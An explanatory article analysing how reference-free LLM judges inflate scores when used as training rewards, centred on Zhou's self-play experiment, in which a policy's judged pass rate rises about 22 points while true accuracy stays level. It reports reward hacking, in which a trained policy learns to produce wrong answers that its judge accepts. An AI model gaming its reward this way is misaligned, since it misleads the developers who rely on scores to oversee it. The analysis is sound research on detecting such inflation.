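# Reference-free LLM judges as training rewards: how much of the measured improvement is real

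## What is a reference-free judge, and why is it used as a reward?

A reference-free judge is a language model that is given a question and a candidate answer, but no correct answer, and returns a score or a verdict. Developers use such judges to compare finished models and also to train models, where the verdict serves as the reward, the number that a training algorithm pushes a model to increase. Judges are practical for this because they can grade any kind of text in any quantity without a human marker or an answer key. But a judge without the correct answer may accept a wrong one, and a model trained on its verdicts may learn to write the kind of wrong answers it accepts. The model's scores then rise while its share of correct answers stays the same.

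### One question, two answers

Here is a problem in the style of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths questions. Mara buys five boxes of 12 pencils, gives away a quarter of her pencils, and then buys one more box. How many pencils does she have? The language model that answers is called the policy. Developers either train it or select from its answers. Before any optimisation, it is called the base policy. Suppose the policy answers this problem twice.

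| Working | Final answer | Correct? | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 = 60. A quarter of 60 is 15, which leaves 45. One more box makes 57. | 57 | Yes | Accept |
| Six boxes hold 72 pencils. A quarter of 72 is 18. 72 − 18 = 54. | 54 | No | Accept |

Every sum in the second answer is right, but the order of events is wrong, since Mara gives pencils away before she buys the last box. A judge that reads the working without solving the problem could easily accept it. Comparing the result with a reference answer, here 57, would reveal the mistake. Developers can either give the judge a reference answer or withhold it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge without one can assess only whether an answer looks correct, not whether it is correct.

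Two verdicts are too few to assess a judge, so studies use rates over many answers. Suppose the policy answers 100 questions, 40 correctly and 60 wrongly, and the judge accepts 36 of the correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Share of all answers that the judge accepts | 0.66 |
| True accuracy | Share of all answers that are correct by a check independent of the judge | 0.40 |
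| Judge–truth gap | Pass rate minus true accuracy | 0.26 |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | Share of correct answers that the judge accepts | 36/40 = 0.90 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of wrong answers that the judge accepts | 30/60 = 0.50 |
| Discrimination | TPR minus FPR | 0.40 |

The false-negative rate, one minus the TPR, is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. Over-crediting means accepting wrong answers. Discrimination, also called Youden's index, is zero when the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, in which case its verdict carries no information about correctness.

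Measuring true accuracy requires a source outside the training loop. Zhou uses a held-out anchor, in which a program compares the policy's final answer with the data set's own answer. Neither the judge nor the policy ever sees the data set's answer, and it never enters the reward. If it were part of the reward, training would push the policy to satisfy the check, and the check would no longer be independent.

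### How a verdict changes a model

A verdict changes nothing until some procedure turns it into an update or a choice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with pairs of answers. In Zhou's version the policy writes four answers to each training question. The same model, now prompted as a judge, scores each of them, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance. A program then pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question, and DPO adjusts the policy's weights to reduce this quantity:

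−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) ] )

Here y⁺ is the accepted answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen reference copy of the model gives to it. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Zhou sets to 0.1, controls how closely the policy stays to the frozen copy. The quantity shrinks as the policy favours the accepted answer more strongly over the rejected one. It doesn't depend on whether either answer is correct, so if the judge accepts a tidy 54 and rejects a clumsily written 57, the update makes 54 more likely. If all four answers to a question receive the same verdict, that question yields no pair.

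In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to one question, the judge scores each, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. In the standard form, given in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token of that answer more probable and a negative one makes it less so, while a clipping rule limits the effect of any single step. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses a variant without the division. Under this variant, if a judge accepts three of eight answers, the mean reward is 0.375, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +0.625 and each rejected one −0.375. A wrong answer among the three receives the same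 +0.625 as a correct one. If the judge accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

Best-of-N selection applies optimisation pressure without changing the policy's weights, and the pressure increases with N. The policy writes N answers, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the policy always gets a question wrong and the judge accepts half of its wrong answers, a single answer passes half the time. Treating the verdicts as independent, the chance that at least one of four answers passes is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, and with sixteen answers it exceeds 0.9999, even though the answer the developer keeps is always wrong. Zhou uses best-of-N with up to sixteen candidates to test whether inflation appears without any training.

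### Why developers want such judges

Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the result. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, programs can check final answers in mathematics and run unit tests on code, but there is no such check for proofs, partial credit or open-ended answers. Kimi, the team behind the Kimi models at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, makes a similar distinction between mathematics and competition coding, which a program can check, and writing a research report, which it can't. A program also can't grade advice to a patient or an essay on a novel by matching the text against a correct answer.

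The older remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train a reward model on those comparisons to output a single number for any new answer. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, says the drawback of this method is that it needs extensive human annotation. A language model that can already read and criticise text needs far fewer labels, or none, to judge answers.

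Judges may be useful even where an answer key exists. When every answer in a group is wrong, the key gives them all a reward of zero, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 training problems. A judge that grades how far each attempt got before its first error can still distinguish attempts that nearly succeeded from those that went wrong early.

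Using an LLM judge as a reward takes extra compute. Liu and colleagues trained their policies on four computing nodes and needed four more to host judges that reason before they score. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks when it built its R1 reasoning model in 2025. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to cost and reward hacking, in which a policy finds outputs that score well without being good.

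### From AI feedback to current practice

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set out the basic idea of training on comparisons made by a language model, which follows a written list of principles and does work that human raters would otherwise do. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues used one model to both write the answers and score them. The model trains on the resulting preferences, then repeats the process. Zhou's self-play experiment uses this kind of loop and adds an independent check.

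In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect proxy for the real goal. Having people grade every stage of the experiment would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model as the ground truth. They trained a proxy reward model on data labelled by the gold model, then optimised the policy against the proxy and scored it separately with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a time and then fell. Liu and colleagues used the same design in 2026 and saw the same pattern with language-model judges that score without reasoning first. Because the gold standard is itself a model, a falling gold score shows only that the two models' scores have diverged, and the gold model may share errors with the proxy. Using mathematics problems with an answer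 key avoids this limitation.

Laboratories adopted model-graded rewards anyway. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own verdicts, with voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more elaborate system. Moonshot AI bases the reward on exact checks wherever they exist, including answer matching for mathematics and unit tests for software. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 generates several responses, then acts as its own critic and ranks them by pairwise comparison against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Some of the rubrics are meant to discourage reward hacking. During training, Moonshot also keeps updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, expecting better judgement there to carry over to tasks without them. The same pipeline uses a judge to remove simulated tool-use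 sessions that don't meet the rubric from the training data, and a separate layer to check for false claims of having followed an instruction.

DeepSeek went further with V4 and dropped scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model that works from rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and answering together. Rule-based checks and test cases still cover the tasks that are easy to verify. DeepSeek reports that this approach gives highly robust scoring from only a small set of human annotations.

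Moonshot trained its later model, *Kimi K3* (2026), with reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe its judge as an agent that writes a rubric and then ranks candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. They add that neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct.

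A rubric such as "The response should support its factual statements" tells a judge what to look for but, unlike a reference answer, leaves it to decide whether the statements are true. These systems are therefore close to reference-free on the tasks where they rely on judges, although a rubric written for one particular question could contain part of the answer. They also differ from the experiments that measure inflation most cleanly. The laboratories use exact checks for mathematics and code and judges for other tasks, whereas Zhou uses a judge to grade mathematics because the answer key allows an exact count of the judge's mistakes. Those mistakes are much harder to count on essays and advice.

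### Noise, leniency and growing leniency

Judges make several kinds of error. The simplest is random noise, where the same answer, submitted twice, gets two different verdicts. Majority voting reduces this noise. On RewardBench, which tests how well a model distinguishes better answers from worse ones, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 87.0 with single verdicts and 89.6 with the majority of six. In training, noise mostly weakens the signal because it doesn't systematically favour right or wrong answers. As an extreme case, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B with a coin flip as the reward. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 0.65 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

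Repeated votes do not correct a standing tendency to accept wrong answers. A judge that overlooks the order of events in the pencil problem will overlook it on each reading, so all six votes will be wrong. This makes the pass rate a poor guide to how good a policy is, but a lenient judge whose error rates hold steady understates improvement rather than exaggerating it. If training raises the number of correct answers among the 100 from 40 to 50 while the TPR stays at 0.90 and the FPR at 0.50, the judge accepts 45 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, 70 in all, against 66 before. The measured gain is 4 points, while the true gain is 10.

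The measured improvement is not real when it comes from the judge accepting more wrong answers as training proceeds. Suppose instead that training leaves 40 answers correct but changes the other 60 so that the judge accepts 54 of them, up from 30. The pass rate rises from 0.66 to 0.90, but the policy is no better at arithmetic. The judge's weights need not change for this to happen, because its FPR depends on which wrong answers it is given, and the policy produces those answers. Zhou reports a change of this kind in self-play on GSM8K, where the pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. Even an error rate measured carefully on the base policy's answers can therefore be out of date after a single round of training.

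## How does the judge's error rate limit the inflation?

A judge inflates its pass rate when it accepts wrong answers and deflates it when it rejects correct ones. The gap between pass rate and true accuracy is exactly the share of all answers wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected, so the judge's error rates limit how large the gap can be. Those error rates can change during training, and the limit changes with them.

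### From two error rates to the gap

Let *a* stand for true accuracy. Correct answers make up a share *a* of the total, and the judge accepts a fraction TPR of them. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − *a*, and the judge accepts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives the pass rate:

pass rate = *a* · TPR + (1 − *a*) · FPR

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the gap:

pass rate − *a* = (1 − *a*) · FPR − *a* · (1 − TPR)

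The first term on the right is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. The judge's correct verdicts cancel out.

In Zhou's GSM8K figures, the base policy answered 1,319 test questions with an accuracy of 0.209, or about 276 correct answers and 1,043 wrong ones. The judge's FPR was 0.651 and its discrimination was 0.313, so its TPR was 0.964. It therefore accepted about 266 correct answers and 679 wrong ones, a pass rate of 0.716. The wrong answers it accepted were 0.515 of the total and the correct answers it rejected were 0.008, so the pass rate exceeded the accuracy by 0.507. Although the judge accepted nearly every correct answer, about 72% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

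The gap can also be negative. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the pass rate overstates accuracy only when accuracy is below FPR / (FPR + FNR), where FNR is the false-negative rate. For example, a judge with an FPR of 0.3 and an FNR of 0.1 overstates accuracies below 0.75 and understates those above it. For Zhou's judge on GSM8K, the crossover is at about 0.95. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the same policy had an accuracy of 0.893 and Zhou found a gap of −0.041, which means the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

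### The total-error bound

Added together, the two terms on the right of the formula are the judge's total error rate, the share of all answers on which its verdict is wrong. Neither term can be negative, and the difference between two such numbers is never larger than their sum. So:

size of the gap ≤ (1 − *a*) · FPR + *a* · (1 − TPR)

If a judge is right on 95% of the answers it scores, its pass rate can't be more than 5 points from the true pass rate. For the base policy on GSM8K, the gap between the two rates is 0.507, just below the judge's total error rate of 0.522, because nearly all of its mistakes go in one direction.

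A small gap is poor evidence that a judge is good, because its false positives and false negatives may cancel. If half the answers are correct and the judge has an FPR of 0.4 and a TPR of 0.6, the gap is zero even though 40% of the verdicts are wrong.

Many judges return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. The formula still works if we replace the FPR with the average score on wrong answers and the TPR with the average score on correct answers. The bound becomes the average distance between the score and the truth, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses this general form and notes that it makes sense only when score and truth share a scale. Changing the score's units would change the gap even if the judge and the policy stayed the same.

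Turning scores into verdicts can also change the gap. Suppose a judge gave every wrong answer 0.6 and every correct answer 0.9. At an accuracy of 0.209, its average score would be 0.66, a gap of 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.5, the one Zhou uses, every answer would pass and the gap would be 0.79. Yet this judge scores every correct answer above every wrong one, so best-of-N selection on its raw scores would always pick a correct answer if there was one. Wahi makes a similar point with a score that exceeds the true reward by the same constant on every answer. Optimising that score does no harm, however large the constant is. So the gap measures how far a reported number is from the truth, and a large gap before training doesn't by itself mean training will go wrong.

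### Splitting a rise in the pass rate

The pass rate is accuracy plus the gap, so a change in the pass rate is the sum of the changes in those two. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the pass rate rose by 0.222 (from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs), but none of that improvement was real, because accuracy fell by 0.007 (from 0.209 to 0.202) and the gap grew by 0.229.

Wahi recommends reporting the growth of the gap separately from its starting value, because a judge that was already lenient is a different problem from an optimiser that exploits the leniency. Zhou reports a gap of 0.74 after self-play, but about 0.51 of that was there before any training. Only the other 0.23, which training added, is inflation caused by optimisation.

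The growth of the gap can itself mislead when accuracy changes, because even a judge with constant error rates has a different gap at a different accuracy. A finer split avoids this:

change in pass rate = (old discrimination) · (change in accuracy) + (1 − new accuracy) · (change in FPR) + (new accuracy) · (change in TPR)

The first term is how much the judge's scores would have risen if its error rates had stayed the same. It is a real gain, scaled down by the judge's discrimination, which is why the lenient judge's scores in the earlier example rose by only 4 points for a 10-point gain. The other two terms come from changes in the judge's error rates on wrong and correct answers.

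Zhou gives the self-judge's post-training error rates for one run, the mildest of the three. The FPR rose to 0.906, while the TPR was almost unchanged at 0.965. At the average accuracy of 0.202, the first term is −0.002, the second is +0.203 and the third is practically zero, so nearly all of the rise came from the judge accepting more wrong answers. The total for this run, about 0.20, is a little below the three-run average of 0.22.

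### Is "gap ≤ 1 − accuracy" a finding?

Zhou's paper highlights a simpler limit, which is that the gap is at most 1 − accuracy. It calls this bound falsifiable and reports verifying it across answer formats, tasks and optimisation methods. The bound follows from the formula above by dropping the term for rejected correct answers and setting the FPR to 1, its largest possible value.

The bound is always true when accuracy and pass rate are measured at the same moment. A pass rate can't exceed 1, so pass rate minus accuracy can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. This holds for any judge, even one that flips a coin or accepts everything, so an experiment that agrees with the bound provides no evidence about judges.

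The ceiling on the gap becomes an empirical claim when it is calculated from the base policy's accuracy before optimisation and the gap is measured afterwards. Zhou makes this substitution, arguing that self-play leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. The claim fails if accuracy drops by more than the share of answers that the judge still rejects. For example, if accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 while the pass rate reached 0.95, the gap would be 0.85, above the predicted ceiling of 0.60. After self-play on GSM8K, the judge still rejected 6.2% of answers, and accuracy had dropped by 0.7 points. Across the four model sizes that Zhou trained, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the largest model came closest to a violation, with a drop of 3.1 points against a rejected share of 7.8%.

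These results therefore support the claim that self-play did not badly damage accuracy, as optimisation against a proxy can, according to Gao, Schulman and Hilton. But that claim is about the policy, and it would be equally true if the judge were excellent.

The ceiling, 1 − accuracy, is useful when the policy is accurate. If the policy is right 95% of the time, the judge can over-credit it by at most 5 points. At low accuracy, the ceiling excludes very little. With an accuracy of 0.209, it is 0.791 whether the judge's FPR is 0.01 or 0.99, although a judge with an FPR of 0.01 can't produce a gap of even 0.01. The product (1 − accuracy) · FPR takes this difference into account. It is also an upper limit on the gap, and Zhou's measurements show that it is much closer to the actual gap than the ceiling is.

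| Answers being scored | 1 − accuracy | (1 − accuracy) · FPR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, base policy | 0.791 | 0.515 | 0.507 |
| Programming problems, base policy | 0.699 | 0.311 | 0.275 |
| GSM8K, after self-play (one run) | 0.798 | 0.723 | 0.716 |

The gap in the last row follows from that run's error rates and the average accuracy. In the second row, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote and judged solutions to problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and hidden unit tests determined which solutions were correct. For that row, the simple ceiling is two and a half times the actual gap, while the product exceeds the gap by only 0.036, the share of correct programs that the judge rejected.

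Between the first and last rows, the ceiling barely changes, but the gap grows by 0.21. Zhou tracks how closely the gap approaches the ceiling, which is informative only because a gap near the ceiling means the judge accepts almost everything. The FPR measures this directly. Zhou also ranks settings before training using a risk score based on the FPR multiplied by 1 − accuracy on the base policy's answers.

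### Why an error rate measured before training goes out of date

The FPR changes with the mix of wrong answers, so a product that uses the FPR measured on the base policy's answers is not a reliable limit on the gap after training. Suppose a policy makes clumsy mistakes, which the judge accepts 20% of the time, and tidy ones, which it accepts 95% of the time. If 40% of the wrong answers are clumsy and 60% tidy, the FPR is 0.65. If training then rewards accepted answers until only 6% of the mistakes are clumsy, the FPR rises to 0.905, even though the judge still accepts each kind of mistake at the same rate. These proportions are invented, but the two FPRs are close to those that Zhou measured before and after self-play.

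A low initial false positive rate (FPR) doesn't prevent inflation either. If the FPR is 0.01 on the base policy's answers, the judge still accepts 1% of the wrong ones, and its FPR would be close to 1 for a policy that learned to write only those.

The same problem affects attempts to correct a pass rate for the judge's errors. Solving the first formula for accuracy gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

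accuracy = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Lee and colleagues apply the correction to language-model judges, estimating the TPR and FPR from answers that people have also marked. They show that, when these rates are known, the correction remains unbiased even if the share of correct answers changes, provided that the TPR and FPR stay the same. They justify this assumption by pointing out that evaluators usually keep the same judge and prompt. During optimisation, the assumption may fail even if the judge and prompt don't change. With the error rates from before training, the correction works on Zhou's base policy, turning a pass rate of 0.716 into an accuracy of 0.21. After self-play, the same rates turn a pass rate of 0.938 into an accuracy of 0.92, although the true accuracy was 0.20.

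A judge's error rates can depend on which model's answers it grades, even when neither model was trained against it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark. On biology, one judge's discrimination was 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's, and the other's was 0.09 and 0.38. The differences were much smaller on mathematics. Using one model's error rates to correct the other's score can reverse a comparison between them. In one case, the corrected estimate favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. The study compares different models rather than one model before and after training, so it doesn't measure how quickly error rates change under optimisation.

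Measuring the rates again after training removes the bias, but the correction may then be too unstable to use. It divides by discrimination, which magnifies any error in the pass rate. For Zhou's judge, the error grows about 3 times before self-play and about 17 times afterwards, when discrimination is 0.059. A one-point error in the pass rate then changes the estimated accuracy by about 17 points. At that stage it is simpler to mark a sample of answers and count how many are correct.

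### A guarantee for best-of-N, and how soon it runs out

Best-of-N selection does allow a guarantee based on the base policy's error rates, because it can return only answers sampled from the base policy. It can return a particular answer only if that answer appears among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's probability under the base policy. Selection therefore makes no answer more than N times as likely as before. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact formula for the selected answer's distribution, which implies the same limit.

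What holds for each answer also holds for any group of answers, including the wrong answers that the judge accepts. Their share of the base policy's output is (1 − *a*) · FPR, so after selection:

gap ≤ N · (1 − *a*) · FPR

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this argument in a proof about judges that rank pairs of answers. The rate at which these judges disagree with the true ranking also grows at most N-fold.

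For the programming problems above, with an accuracy of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.445, the share of wrong but accepted programs is 0.311. The guarantee limits the gap to 0.62 for two samples, 0.93 for three, 1.24 for four and about 5 for sixteen. If accuracy doesn't fall, the gap can't exceed 0.70 anyway, so the guarantee is useless from three samples on. To guarantee a gap of no more than 0.05 with sixteen samples at this accuracy, the judge would need an FPR below 0.0045, about a hundredth of what Zhou measured.

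The gap grew much more slowly than that. In Zhou's best-of-N test on these problems, it rose from 0.20 with one sample to 0.588 with sixteen, slightly less than threefold. The curve starts at 0.20 rather than 0.275 because the two analyses treat unreadable judgements differently. The gap could have grown sixteenfold only if errors had been rare to begin with, and they were common.

Even rare judge errors can do more damage as N, the number of sampled answers, grows. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove an upper bound on the loss from judge error. The bound grows with the square root of the product of N and the judge's mean squared error on the base policy's answers. They also construct cases where the loss grows at that rate, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on N. In these cases, the judge badly overrates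 some answers that the base policy rarely writes. A large sample is more likely to include one of these answers, and the judge then picks it. In their experiments on GSM8K with a trained reward model, accuracy first rose with N and then fell.

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, there is a sharper result about very large N. Once some samples pass, best-of-N has no way to choose among them except at random, so the accuracy of the selected answer approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove that a judge that never rejects a correct answer has a limit of

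*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) · FPR)

which is below 1 whenever the FPR is above zero. If the judge instead makes only the opposite mistake, rejecting some correct answers but never accepting a wrong one, accuracy still approaches 1 and merely takes more samples to get there. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that reducing false positives should come first. When a judge makes both kinds of mistake, rejecting correct answers lowers the limit too, because fewer of the accepted answers are then correct.

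With Zhou's programming figures, including the correct programs that the judge rejected, the limit is 46%. The selected programs passed the unit tests only 29% of the time with sixteen samples, up from 27% with one. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that the theorem applies to repeated samples for a single question, and questions differ. On problems that the policy never solves, more samples only increase the chance that the judge accepts a wrong program, as in the earlier best-of-N example. Average error rates don't show these differences, so a limit calculated from them overstates the benefit of best-of-N.

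### Training has no N

Training can make an answer thousands of times more likely, so no N-fold limit applies. Developers can instead restrict the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, *d*, which measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for an answer. Wahi shows that if the judge's error on any single answer lies in a range of width M, the gap can't change by more than M · √(*d*/2). For accept-or-reject verdicts the error is −1, 0 or 1, so M is 2. To guarantee that the gap grows by no more than 0.05, developers would have to keep *d* at or below 0.00125. Best-of-N with only two samples can reach a divergence of 0.19, by the formula of Beirami and colleagues, and the bound on the gap's growth is then 0.62.

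Distance is also a poor predictor of the gap. Wahi gives an example with three possible answers, all worthless, where the judge gives the second full marks. A base policy that picks among them at random has a gap of 0.33. One new policy diverges from the base by 0.280, mostly towards the first answer, and its gap falls to 0.15. Another diverges by only 0.013, towards the second answer, and its gap rises to 0.40. A limit on distance therefore works best when the policy has no particular tendency to move towards the judge's mistakes, but training on the judge's verdicts creates that tendency.

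## How much did scores inflate in the controlled self-play experiment?

In Zhou's self-play experiment, the pass rate rose by 22 points while accuracy stayed level, so scores can rise a lot without any improvement. The experiment is weak evidence on whether such training can improve a model, because even a perfect reward raised accuracy by only about 3 points.

### The self-play loop

Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, is both the policy and the judge. Each iteration uses 128 questions from GSM8K's training set, with four answers to each, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs of accepted and rejected answers for at most 96 steps. Zhou uses LoRA, a training method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. The policy then answers the 1,319 test questions, which it has never trained on.

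The policy must reply only in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with two fields, "final_answer" and "trace". Zhou also switches off the model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before replying, and limits each reply to 640 tokens. The judge also replies in JSON, using at most 256 tokens to give a score for correctness, a score for reasoning and an explanation. Zhou prompts it to grade strictly and to solve the problem independently.

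The order of these fields probably matters a great deal. A language model writes from left to right, so a policy that follows the listed order writes its answer before any working. The "trace" then justifies a number it has already chosen. The judge likewise writes its score before its explanation, so it has nowhere to do the independent solving that its prompt requires.

Fewer than a hundred training pairs per iteration were enough to produce the inflation. Only questions with mixed verdicts yield a pair. At the base policy's pass rate, about 94 of the 128 questions would do so if all were equally likely to pass, and fewer if the pass rate varied between questions.

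The error rates from the previous section give a rough idea of what the policy learned from those pairs. Before training, about 72% of accepted answers and 97% of rejected ones were wrong. If answers were paired at random, about 70% of pairs would contain two wrong answers, 27% would have a correct answer accepted over a wrong one, and 2% would have a wrong answer accepted over a correct one. The real mix will differ, since both answers in a pair come from the same question. But most of the training signal must have come from the judge's preferences between wrong answers, and very little of it pushed the policy away from correct ones. This is consistent with accuracy staying level.

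### Before and after training

These are averages over three runs that differ only in their random seed.

| | Base policy | After self-play | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.716 | 0.938 | +0.222 |
| True accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 | −0.007 |
| Judge–truth gap | 0.507 | 0.736 | +0.229 |

The final gap overstates the effect of optimisation about threefold, because most of it existed before training. With 1,319 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.011, so the small fall in accuracy is indistinguishable from no change. The answer key is unlikely to be the problem, because GSM8K answers are whole numbers that a program can match unambiguously.

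Because one model both answers and judges, training might have changed its judging as well as its answers. Zhou checked this with a judge whose weights stayed frozen throughout, and its FPR rose too. The policy must therefore have started to write wrong answers that the same judge is more likely to accept.

In the Qwen runs, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter, even though a judge may mistake a longer answer for a more careful one. This may be partly because a short justification gives the judge fewer steps to object to, but the lengths alone can't establish that.

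### Two of five Gemma runs did not inflate

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, as both policy and judge. Each of five runs used the same loop and 256 test questions.

| Run | Pass rate | True accuracy | Inflated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.652 → 0.813 | 0.242 → 0.234 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.656 → 0.863 | 0.242 → 0.234 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.242 → 0.230 | No |
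| 4 | 0.652 → 0.816 | 0.242 → 0.254 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.652 → 0.641 | 0.242 → 0.242 | No |

In the three inflated runs, the FPR rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. Zhou also scored the first of these runs on all 1,319 test questions, where the gap grew from 0.41 to 0.62. In the other two runs, the pass rate fell slightly, possibly by chance. Across all five runs, the average rise was about 0.09, less than half the rise with Qwen.

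Zhou concludes that whether a run finds the judge's weakness is partly a matter of luck. Three out of five runs is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 15% to 95%, so five runs are too few to show how much luck matters. A developer can therefore infer little about the next training run from one clean run. The effect was also weaker in a partial replication with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B than with Qwen.

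In the inflated runs, Gemma's outputs grew longer, while Qwen's grew shorter. The share of Gemma's outputs that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%, compared with 12% and 23% in the two clean runs. Zhou's DPO loss adjusts for answer length in the Gemma runs but not in the Qwen runs, so the difference may come from the training method as much as from the models. Whatever the cause, neither longer nor shorter answers are a reliable sign of this kind of inflation.

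### A perfect reward barely raised accuracy

DPO could raise the pass rate regardless of the reward. To test this, Zhou ran the same loop but replaced the judge's verdict with exact match against the answer key. The inflation disappeared, so the judge's verdicts caused it.

Even in the control, where the reward never makes a mistake, accuracy rose by only about 0.03, so there was little to gain. Training on the judge's verdicts lowered accuracy by 0.007, which left the policy about 4 points below the result with the best reward available. That gap is real but small, and we can't infer from it how a judge would perform in a set-up where a good reward produces large gains.

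Zhou interprets the control as showing that the policy itself limits how much any reward can improve it. That explanation is incomplete, because Zhou also found that the same Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems as an independent solver. The set-up kept the policy from using an ability it already had.

Training with answer keys has produced much larger gains on the same questions. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on pairs of correct and incorrect GSM8K answers, each with its reasoning written out first. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one iteration and to 81.6% after four. The training loss adds a term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the correct answer. One round of plain DPO on the same pairs reached 61.8%, a gain of about 6 points.

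Zhou uses plain DPO and far less data than Pang and colleagues, who trained on 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per iteration. Pang and colleagues also added a human-written solution to each question, so even the hardest questions had a correct answer to learn from. Zhou's control had no added solutions, so at an accuracy of 0.209, at most about 78 of the 128 questions would produce both a correct and a wrong attempt. Zhou's longest self-play runs lasted five iterations, with three seeds, and each run covered at most 640 questions.

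### How much does suppressing reasoning matter?

The low starting accuracy is mostly due to the answer format. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a GSM8K score of 87.8% for the pretrained Qwen3-4B, before any instruction training, when its prompt includes four worked examples, and 78.0% for the pretrained Gemma-3-12B. In Zhou's experiments, the two models start at 21% and 24%.

JSON alone lowers accuracy by far less than that. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models for answers in JSON and other formats. On MATH500, JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 9 points when they only requested it in the prompt, and by 16 points when software also blocked any token that would break the format. Their JSON answers had a field for reasoning before the field for the answer. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step recovered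 most of the lost accuracy.

A loss of more than 60 points suggests that Zhou's policy had almost no chance to reason before it answered. An output format can cause this. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer a simple word puzzle in JSON. Every reply put the answer before the reasoning, and accuracy dropped sharply. The order of Zhou's two fields makes the same explanation likely.

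This choice makes wrong answers common, which gives the judge many chances to over-credit. At the 93% accuracy that Qwen3-4B reaches as a solver, the gap could never exceed 0.07, so a rise of 0.23 would be impossible. The choice also prevents the policy from improving in the most obvious way, by reasoning better before answering. The policy can still earn more reward by improving its justifications, even if its arithmetic doesn't improve.

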